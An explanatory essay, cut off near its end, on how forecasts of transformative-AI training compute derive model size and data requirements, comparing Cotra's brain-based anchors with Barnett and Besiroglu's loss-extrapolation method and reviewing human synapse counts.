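# How large a model do estimates of transformative-AI training compute assume? Brain synapse counts and compute-optimal scaling

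## How does an assumed model size become an estimate of training compute?

Transformative AI (TAI) means artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. People who try to forecast its arrival often start by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) assumes a model roughly the size of the human brain and then works out how much data it would need. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) instead start from how well the model must perform and derive its size from that.

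Computation is only one ingredient of an AI system, but forecasters favour it partly because they can measure it. Another reason, according to Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report, is that many of the techniques behind modern AI had existed for decades but became competitive only once researchers had more computing power. Even so, computation may not be the bottleneck. Karnofsky notes in *Forecasting transformative AI* that a developer who could pay for all the computation would also need researchers, experiments and a workable way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task, and that the last of these might be prohibitively difficult.

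### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. Training sets their values by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the right answers and adjusting the parameters slightly to make similar predictions more accurate.

A language model guesses the next token. Tokens are the units of text that the model reads, mostly short words and pieces of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens. That is about 0.7 words per token, close to the usual rule of thumb of three quarters.

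Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one in ten the loss would be 2.3. Even the best possible model would have a loss above zero on real text, because the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. The loss above that minimum is called the reducible loss, and more parameters and more data can remove it.

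A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute, C, is a total, so its unit is the FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate and describes the speed of a machine. (Many papers write "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP, which looks confusingly like the rate.)

### Where C = 6ND comes from

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token. Nearly all of these parameters are weights, and the network multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. With two operations per parameter, the forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

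Learning also takes a backward pass. The training program starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the layers. At each layer it does two calculations, each about as large as the forward one: it finds how a small change in the layer's own weights would alter the loss, and it finds what error signal to hand to the layer before. This adds about 4N FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly put the cost of training at about 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens that gives

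C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI's Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, makes a convenient example. It has 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide. For a standard transformer the parameter count is about 12 × layers × width², which here comes to 1.74 × 10^11, close to the 175 billion that the paper reports. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training, so

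C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23. A machine that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would need about ten years for it.

The formula leaves out attention, the computation a transformer spends comparing each token with the earlier ones in its context. The amount depends on the length of the context as well as the network's shape. For GPT-3, with its context of 2,048 tokens, the attention term given by Kaplan and colleagues is about 1.4 per cent of the 2N term. It would be larger than the 2N term if a model of the same shape trained throughout on contexts a hundred times longer. Researchers also differ on which parameters to count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of a disagreement between two scaling studies to the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which one study excluded and the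 other included. At GPT-3's size, those tables hold well under one per cent of the parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a fraction of its parameters, so N is by convention the number of active parameters, those used for any one token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. Its training on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count in the formula would give a figure about thirty times too high.

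The formula also covers only the main phase of training. Developers now often add a phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and learns from how they score. For this phase, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes per generated token to the usual 6N, for a total of about 10N. These corrections matter little here because most are a few per cent or a small multiple, while estimates of training compute for transformative AI differ by many powers of ten.

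### One equation and three unknowns

N alone does not determine C. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3's. To get a value for C, a forecaster needs two further conditions from outside the equation, and this is where the two methods differ.

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, which published it as a working draft for comment and did not adopt it as an institutional view. She estimates the year in which an AI project might first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. Her estimate combines six hypotheses, called anchors, about what the brain implies for training. The evolution and lifetime anchors give a total number of FLOP directly, while the three neural-network anchors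 and the genome anchor require a model size. According to Epoch AI's summary, these last four have 75 per cent of the weight in her distribution, with 65 per cent on the neural-network anchors and 10 per cent on the genome anchor.

On the neural-network anchors, her first condition is a size. She takes a model that runs on about ten times her central estimate of the brain's computation and gives it the parameter count usual for a network of that power, which comes to about 3 × 10^14. Her second condition is a rule for data, and the two together give

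Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

P is the number of parameters (N elsewhere). F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. K·P^α is the number of such horizons the model must train on, with K and α estimated from theory and from existing models. Like 6ND, the formula multiplies compute per unit of data by an amount of data. Cotra names H as her biggest source of uncertainty, so accepting her model size still leaves much of the compute estimate unsettled.

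Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, published their method in February 2023, partly because they were dissatisfied with Cotra's. They object that her model has many free variables, that its distribution of compute requirements spans more than 20 powers of ten, and that it makes no checkable predictions about intermediate milestones. They wanted a simpler method, based on measured scaling behaviour, that would give an upper bound on the compute required. The third objection seems the easiest to verify, since loss can be measured on today's models. Their advantage on the width of the distribution is less obvious, since they describe their own estimate as highly speculative.

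*(Correction: I garbled the last two sentences of the paragraph above. They should read: "The complaint about checking has the most force, since anyone can measure the loss of today's models. On width their advantage is less obvious: they describe their own estimate as highly speculative.")*

They first choose how many tokens of output an expert should need to tell the model's writing from a human's, and convert that number into a target loss. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), then gives the pairs of N and D that reach the target. There are many such pairs, because a smaller model can make up for its size by training on more text. So they add a second condition, that no other split of the same compute between parameters and tokens would give a lower loss. Only one pair meets both conditions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and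 colleagues (2022) fitted the scaling law to more than 400 language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

| | Brain-based method | Loss extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Made by | Cotra, Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Barnett and Besiroglu, Epoch, 2023 |
| Purpose | Forecast when training becomes affordable | Upper bound on training compute |
| First condition | N, from the brain's computation | Target loss, from a level of performance |
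| Second condition | Data rule: grows with N, scaled by horizon length | Compute-optimal split between N and D |
| Model size is | an input | an output |

Both results hold algorithms fixed. Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI's interactive forecast, which builds on the 2023 method, counts "effective FLOP", the compute a developer would need with 2023 algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, so a forecast of dates also needs a guess about how fast algorithms will improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra's median date in the 2050s now looks implausible mainly because she underestimated that rate. Such an error can make the date wrong without being evidence against the assumed model size.

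### Why size counts more than once

A larger model takes more compute to train on each token, because every token passes through more parameters. It also needs more training tokens, because Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when they increased either the number of parameters (N) or the number of tokens (D) and held the other fixed.

Suppose someone built GPT-3 ten times larger. On the same 300 billion tokens, training would take ten times the compute, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On ten times as many tokens it would take a hundred times the compute, about 3 × 10^25. In general, if r is the tokens-per-parameter ratio, then D = rN and

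C = 6N × rN = 6rN²

If the ratio r of training tokens to parameters is fixed, training compute C grows with the square of the parameter count N. The results of Hoffmann and colleagues are commonly read as r = 20, which gives C = 120N².

The power of model size with which training compute grows depends on how quickly the training data must grow. If tokens need to grow only as N^0.74, the relation that Kaplan and colleagues found for avoiding overfitting, a tenfold larger model takes about 55 times the compute. In one set of projections from Hoffmann and colleagues, it takes about 110 times the compute. Cotra's formula keeps the ratio of F to P fixed, so compute also grows as a power of model size, P^(1+α). She also expects developers to look for designs with fewer parameters for a given amount of computation, because they would need less data.

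Loss extrapolation is less sensitive to a misjudged model size than the brain-based method is. It uses the N that reaches the target loss with the least compute. The compute needed changes little near that minimum, so a somewhat larger or smaller model reaches the same loss with only slightly more compute. Cotra cites a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, for the human brain. If each synapse counts as one parameter and the tokens-per-parameter ratio stays fixed, the brain-based estimate of training compute is 100 times higher at the top of that range than at the bottom.

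## How does the brain-based method set model size and training data?

Cotra starts from the brain's computation and derives a parameter count and an amount of training data from it, mostly by multiplying and dividing very rough numbers. Her parameter count is in the same range as the brain's synapse count, although she doesn't get it by counting synapses.

### The brain's computation

Her central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. It draws on work by a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. He leans most on one that looks at the brain's mechanisms. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which pass through synapses.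 The usual estimate of this kind is

brain FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 spikes pass through synapses every second. If one FLOP is enough to imitate each spike, the total could be as low as 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Reaching the top of his range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would require about 50 FLOP per spike even at the highest synapse count and firing rate.

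Earlier writers had used much the same method. In 1989, for example, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10^16 operations a second. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates, which run from about 10^12 to 10^17 and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume. Because they share a method, they don't corroborate one another, and a flaw in that method would make all nine wrong.

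Carlsmith's other methods serve mostly as checks. One scales up from a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that matching the retina takes 10^9 calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Another method sets an upper limit by combining the brain's energy use with the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

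The recipe estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than necessary. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for a crossing, though a better engineer might use fewer. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the recipe captures what matters. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that no model yet captures even half the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, and he prefers to plan around the most conservative estimates. Others start from simple neuron models, which have had some success, and want a strong reason before adding complexity. Much of the disagreement seems to be about which side has the burden of proof.

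Cotra then multiplies by ten, so in her central case a transformative model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The factor of ten is a judgement about how neural networks of 2020 compared with brains. To support it, she cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. He found that human technologies tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy consumption, the measure Cotra considers the closest analogue to the brain's FLOP/s. Her factor is at the low end of that range.

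She counts computation per subjective second so that hardware speed doesn't affect the comparison. A person reads three or four words a second, so a model that ran on 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s but read 3,000 to 4,000 words a second would perform about as much computation per subjective second as a person.

### From computation to parameters

To turn computation into a parameter count, Cotra needs to know how much work each parameter does:

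N = FLOP per subjective second ÷ (FLOP per parameter per forward pass × forward passes per subjective second)

She estimates that typical architectures use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per forward pass. A plain feedforward network, where signals run once from input to output, uses about 2. Convolutional networks use more because they apply the same parameters at many positions in an image. Within each family of architectures, the ratio stays roughly constant as networks grow, which is her justification for extending it to a network far larger than any in existence.

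The number of forward passes per second is a choice, since whoever runs the model can speed it up or slow it down. Cotra asks what a model would need to work at human speed, and arrives at 0.1 to 10 passes a second from three comparisons:

- Each synapse in the brain receives a spike about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If parameters are roughly like synapses, the model should use each parameter about that often.
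- People speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and type slightly more than 1. A model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up.
- Human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and closer to 100 for fighter pilots and professional video-game players. If each pass produces one action, matching that takes 4 to 10 passes a second.

Together, the two ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Dividing 10^16 by these numbers gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters.

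The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 10^15, but Cotra chooses a lower value because she thinks high ratios of computation to parameters are somewhat more likely than low ones, since researchers have a reason to keep parameter counts low. She therefore shifts her whole probability distribution for the model's computation down by 1.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 30, to get a distribution for parameters. The computation distribution is centred on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so the parameter distribution is centred on about 3 × 10^14.

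Extrapolating from the language models of 2020 would have given a somewhat higher parameter count. A dense transformer performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and someone who reads four words a second takes in about five tokens in that time. At roughly 10 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, a scaled-up GPT-3 running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 10^15 parameters. Cotra's central figure includes a guess that each parameter will be used for about three times as much computation as in that design.

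The shift also leaves out uncertainty about the ratio. Cotra's range for the ratio covers four powers of ten, but she applies a single value for simplicity, so her distribution for the parameter count is exactly as wide as her distribution for computation. She acknowledges that engineers can build systems with very different ratios. Her examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has few parameters for its computation, and GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many.

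### Where the synapse count comes in

Cotra's estimate of 3 × 10^14 parameters falls in the logarithmic middle of the usual range for the brain's synapse count, 10^14 to 10^15, but she never sets one parameter equal to one synapse. The synapse count affects her estimate mainly through brain FLOP/s, because it is a factor in the FLOP/s estimates that Carlsmith favours. One of her three arguments about forward passes also relies on an analogy between synapses and parameters, but it uses the firing rate rather than the number of synapses. Finally, she notes that her estimate is slightly smaller than the synapse count.

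This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the synapse count was an input to the calculation. A brain with 3 × 10^14 synapses that performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses about 3 FLOP per synapse each second. Cotra's model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second with 3 × 10^14 parameters, or about 30 FLOP per parameter. She has given the model ten times the brain's computation and, in effect, ten times as much computation per parameter as the brain uses per synapse. The two factors cancel, so the parameter count equals the synapse count. If the model used only 3 FLOP per parameter each subjective second, it would need 3 × 10^15 parameters.

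A revised synapse count would therefore change Cotra's answer only if it changed the estimate of brain FLOP/s. If neuroscientists found twice as many synapses firing half as often, her parameter count would stay the same. A different estimate of the FLOP needed to imitate a spike would change it, even if the number of synapses were known exactly. Her method gives 3 × 10^12 parameters at the low end of Carlsmith's range and 3 × 10^16 at the high end. These parameter counts differ by a factor of 10,000, while estimates of the synapse count differ by a factor of ten.

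Cotra offers one check that doesn't rely on her arithmetic for the human brain. If capability grows with size as she supposes, the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what those models could do. The check is loose because nobody has a good way to compare a language model's abilities with a bee's.

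### How many data points the model needs

With Cotra's central values for K and α, her data rule K·P^α becomes

data points ≈ 1,700 × P^0.8

Because the exponent is below 1, a larger model needs more data in total but less for each parameter. At GPT-3's 175 billion parameters the rule gives 1.7 × 10^12 data points, nearly ten per parameter. For P = 3 × 10^14, P^0.8 is about 3.8 × 10^11, so the model needs

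1,700 × 3.8 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points

or about two per parameter.

This extrapolates from models with at most a few hundred billion parameters to one more than a thousand times larger, so a small error in α becomes a large error in the data requirement. With K held fixed, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.75 would cut the data requirement at 3 × 10^14 parameters by a factor of five. An exponent of 1, which later scaling results support, would raise it. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton calculated that with an exponent of 1, a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would take ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated.

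A data point in this rule isn't a token. It is one effective horizon of experience, and its length depends on the task.

### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length, H, depends on how long a small change to the model takes to show its effect. In writing grammatical English, the effect shows almost immediately because nearly every token tests the model's grammar, while in running a company, the effects of slightly better judgement might take years to show. Training compute is proportional to H because the model has to run for H subjective seconds to produce each data point.

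Cotra's example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does shows how the pieces fit together. People take hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, say 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The data rule gives about 6.5 × 10^10 data points, so

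training FLOP ≈ 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25

(Her printed calculation shows 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the total she reports matches 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she calls optimistic for 2020, the training run would cost about $200 million. With a horizon of one second, it would cost about $65,000.

Many useful jobs seem to have short horizons. A customer-service call lasts a few minutes, but Cotra expects its effective horizon to be much shorter, since most of the learning is in producing sensible English and most replies depend only on what the customer has just said. She thinks it likely that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 per cent of economically valuable human work.

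A transformative model might need the ability to learn efficiently, which is harder to train. Professional players of games such as StarCraft and Dota practise for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, and OpenAI Five on 7,000 subjective years of Dota. Cotra argues that a single model couldn't transform the economy unless it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubts that anyone will design such an efficient training algorithm by hand. Ordinary training would instead have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning.

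The long horizons come from an analogy with evolution. In her view, natural selection produced human learning ability over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it takes a generation to tell which of two similar animals learns better, it might take about as much experience to tell which of two similar models does. A training run could then consist of many copies of a model competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes several subjective years long. The developer would have to run the model at thousands of forward passes a second to finish in a reasonable time.

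Cotra treats this as a naive default, and she lists several ways around it:

- People can give feedback on whether an action is likely to pay off later, so the model need not wait for the result. Adults do this for children when they praise homework and tooth-brushing.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together to make a long decision. They can then train the model to imitate the decision directly.
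- Some skills carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic on small numbers may be able to apply them to large ones.
- The long-term part of a task may be simple, so that a few long examples are enough to learn it. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five beat human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

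Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, so H is an average over the training data, and a small share of very long examples can account for most of it. If 1 per cent of the data points last a subjective year and the rest last a second, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra tries a model in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next one, and so on, from one second up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. She had no data to determine q, and says that differing intuitions on this question drove much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she spoke to.

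Measurement may not settle it either. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that published scaling exponents vary a lot and that many are probably wrong, even though first-rate teams ran the experiments. If measuring a task's horizon requires such careful work, it is hard to see how a forecaster could guess the horizon of a task nobody has set up yet.

### From data to training compute

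Cotra splits the possible horizons into three bands, each covering three powers of ten, and spreads the probability evenly over each band on a logarithmic scale. These bands give the short-, medium- and long-horizon versions of the neural-network anchor, which all use the same model. The table compares her reported medians with the product of the central values, which for the short horizon is 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32.

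| | Range of H | Middle of range | Product of central values (FLOP) | Reported median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 15% |

(Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band, but a band of three powers of ten that ends at 32 years has to start at about 12 days.)

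The products exceed the medians by a factor of about 20 for the short horizon, 7 for the medium and 2 for the long. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives medians of 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, and swaps the weights on the short and long horizons.

Rounding probably explains much of the conflict over the medians. The three versions differ only in H, and each band is 1,000 times the previous one, so each median should also be 1,000 times the previous one. Neither set of figures has that spacing. If the medium-horizon value of 3 × 10^34 is right, the other two should be about 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37. Both are about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale, so the first could round to 10^31 or 10^32, and the second to 10^37 or 10^38.

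Epoch AI's 10^32 could also be the short-horizon median after a later adjustment in Cotra's method. Cotra reasons that if amounts of compute already affordable in 2020 were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model by then, so she cuts probability from the low end of each distribution. The short-horizon version loses about 10 per cent, which raises its median. This wouldn't explain why Epoch AI's long-horizon figure is lower than Cotra's, since the cut can only raise a median.

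The products are about seven times the medians of 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 in all three cases. Some gap is expected because Cotra multiplies whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. This is particularly true when the inputs are skewed or depend on each other, as the model's computation and parameter count do here. Rounding the exponent could also matter, since a value of 0.75 would remove most of the gap. Cotra doesn't say in Part 3 of her report how much each of these contributes.

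A factor of seven is small compared with the other uncertainties. If the brain's FLOP/s were ten times higher, the model would perform ten times as much computation per subjective second and have ten times as many parameters. It would then need 6.3 times as many data points, so training compute would be about 63 times higher. Carlsmith's range of four powers of ten for the brain becomes about seven powers of ten in training compute, while the three bands of H cover nine.

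### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor hypothesis keeps the brain-based estimate of the model's computation, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but assumes far fewer parameters. It gives the model about 7.5 × 10^8, matching the number of bytes of information in the human genome. The motivation is that natural selection acted on compact genomes that give rise to large brains, rather than adjusting each synapse separately, and human researchers might be able to do something similar.

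The data rule is the same as before. At this size it gives about 2.1 × 10^10 data points, or 28 per parameter. Cotra assumes that the model needs some ability that took evolution whole generations to improve, so she lets H range from 1 to 32 subjective years, with a middle value of about 5. Her median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. (The product of central values is again too high, this time by a factor of about 12. The exponent has less effect on a small model, so rounding it can't be the only reason for these gaps.)

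This anchor shows how the parameter count affects data and training compute when the model's computation stays fixed. Reducing the parameters from 3 × 10^14 to 7.5 × 10^8, a factor of 400,000, cuts the data by a factor of about 30,000. If H is the same, training compute falls by the same factor as the data.

Cotra's main doubt about the genome anchor is whether researchers could design such a model. Each parameter would have to account for more than ten million FLOP per subjective second, compared with about 30 on the neural-network anchors. Designers of an ordinary network don't need to know much about how to solve the problem, but packing the same computation into so few parameters would require building in a great deal of knowledge, perhaps an understanding of how genes direct the growth of a brain. She adds that such a design would have saved developers a lot of compute on language, games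 and images, so they would probably be using it already if it were easy to find. Even with the right design, today's training methods might not find good values for the parameters, or might need far more data than the rule predicts.

Cotra's other argument against the hypothesis uses video games. The mouse genome holds about as much information as the human one. If the number of long data points depended on the genome, a mouse-like model should be able to learn to pick up new games from about 7.5 × 10^8 data points, each an hour long. At 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, that comes to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than $3 million, compared with $200 million for the ordinary network. As of 2020, nobody had produced such a model despite various attempts, which she takes as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. How strong this evidence is depends on what the genome anchor means. Nobody had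 a genome-like architecture with which to run the $3 million experiment, so the failure is mostly explained by her first doubt and adds little to it.

It counts for more against another reading, which Cotra finds more plausible overall. In this reading, the model is an ordinary neural network, and the genome indicates only how many of its data points need a long horizon. By the data rule, 2.1 × 10^10 of the 6.5 × 10^14 data points would need one, or about one in 30,000. If each of those lasts about five years and the rest are very short, the average horizon is about an hour and a half, which falls in the medium band. The genome then lowers the estimate of H, but the model still has about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

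## Is a synapse comparable to a model parameter?

Cotra gets her model size from the brain's computation, but many people estimate it directly from the number of synapses. They reason that the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so a brain-scale model has 10^14 to 10^15 parameters. This assumes that the synapse count is about right and that one synapse does roughly the job of one parameter.

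### Counting synapses

Researchers estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by counting a tiny sample and multiplying. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003), in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, did this for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, in five men who had died at an average age of about 22. They used stereology, a method of estimating three-dimensional quantities from thin slices, and needed both the volume of the neocortex and the density of its synapses.

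For the volume, they sliced one hemisphere of each brain, laid a grid of points over the slices and counted the points that fell on cortex. The neocortex came to 590 cubic centimetres on average. For the density, they took eight small blocks per brain from random places and photographed pairs of neighbouring sections, each less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, under an electron microscope. They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one section of a pair and not in the other. (A large synapse runs through more sections than a small one, so counting every synapse in view would count the large ones too often.) The tissue had shrunk by 22 per cent during preparation, and after correcting for this they found about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre:

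2.8 × 10^8 per mm³ × 5.9 × 10^5 mm³ ≈ 1.65 × 10^14 synapses

That is about 6,900 synapses per neuron in the neocortex. They counted only 288 synapses per hemisphere on average, so each counted synapse represents more than half a trillion. Estimates for the five brains ranged from 130 to 193 trillion, but much of that spread is probably sampling error. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), which reports 164 trillion for what seem to be the same five brains, attributes about two-thirds of the variance to imprecise measurement. The figure of 0.15 quadrillion in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* comes from a group that shares several authors with these studies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

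Multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron is quicker but less reliable. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives 86 billion neurons for the whole brain and 16 billion for the cerebral cortex. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the total could be from 61 to 99 billion, and the three studies of the cortex in the review have averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. At 7,000 synapses per neuron, those averages give 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. The phrase "synapses per neuron" is also ambiguous. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product because every synapse joins two neurons, which is right only if the figure includes both incoming and outgoing synapses. Tang and colleagues divided all the synapses by all the neurons, so halving their figure would miss half the synapses.

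### What the reconstructions add

More recently, researchers have reconstructed small pieces of brain completely. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes about a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The team cut it into 5,019 sections, photographed them, and used software to trace the cells and find the synapses. The software found 149.9 million synapses, and after correcting for its errors the team estimated about 153 million. Spot checks showed that the software missed 11 per cent of excitatory synapses, which make the next neuron more likely to fire, and 35 per cent of inhibitory ones, which make it less likely. Taken alone, those rates suggest a total of at least 160 million.

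The fragment has 153 million synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres, only a little over half the density that Tang and colleagues measured. At that density, a neocortex of 590 cubic centimetres would have fewer than 9 × 10^13 synapses. But Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* puts the number of neurons in the fragment at about 16,000, which works out at about 9,500 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, 16 billion cortical neurons would have 1.5 × 10^14 synapses, close to the older estimate. The fragment seems to have few synapses mainly because its neurons are far apart. It is also one piece of one person's brain, and the team couldn't rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or its treatment.

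Synapses are much denser in mouse cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the MICrONS dataset, in which software detected 524 million synapses in a block of 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 millimetres. By the team's checks, 96 per cent of the detections were real and the software found 89 per cent of the synapses present. Correcting for both gives about 6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, roughly four times the density of the human fragment, so a mouse count can't simply stand in for a human one.

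### From the cortex to the whole brain

No comparable count exists for the rest of the human brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) scales up from the neocortex, multiplying its synapse count by 1.3 because it takes up about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, or by 2.3 because it uses about 44 per cent of the brain's energy. A count of 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain, and a count of 1.65 × 10^14 gives 2.1 to 3.8 × 10^14.

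The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, adds few synapses to the brain's total even though it has most of the neurons. Nearly all of these neurons are granule cells, which have only a few synapses each. 70 billion granule cells with five synapses each would have 3.5 × 10^11 synapses. The cerebellum's large Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 each, but there are only about 15 million of them, so they have at most 3 × 10^12 in total. Together these come to about 2 per cent of the neocortical count, which makes the lower multiplier look more plausible.

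It is hard to find a measurement behind the figure of 10^15 synapses. AI Impacts traced the range of 10^14 to 10^15 to a website that gave no source. Wikipedia's figure of 7 × 10^14 looks like a mistake, since it multiplies all 100 billion neurons by 7,000, which is the average number of synapses per neuron in the neocortex alone. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* quotes a 2005 article that gives a density of a trillion synapses per cubic centimetre and a total of 0.15 quadrillion. Those numbers are consistent only if the cortex has a volume of 150 cubic centimetres, about a quarter of its real size.

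Another common claim, that a three-year-old has 10^15 synapses and later loses many of them, appears to put the number too high. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that density peaks at the age of one to two, about 50 per cent above the adult mean. Even a brain of adult size would have only 3 to 6 × 10^14 synapses at that density, compared with 2 to 4 × 10^14 at the adult mean.

The best argument for a number near 10^15 is that cortical synapse density is higher than Tang and colleagues found. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 6.6 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, which would mean 3.9 × 10^14 in the neocortex and 5 to 9 × 10^14 in the whole brain. Counts in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* come to about 5 × 10^8 per cubic millimetre in part of the human temporal lobe, but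 they exclude cell bodies and blood vessels, so they overstate the density of the cortex as a whole. The range of 10^14 to 10^15 covers all these estimates, but the direct counts suggest a total in its lower half, at about 2 to 4 × 10^14.

### The argument for equating them

Early neural networks borrowed the idea of an adjustable weight from the synapse, and the argument for comparing the two goes roughly like this:

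1. Each synapse has a strength, which determines how much a signal from one neuron affects the next, and the strength can change.
2. Learning consists mainly of changes to these strengths, much as training consists of changes to a network's weights.
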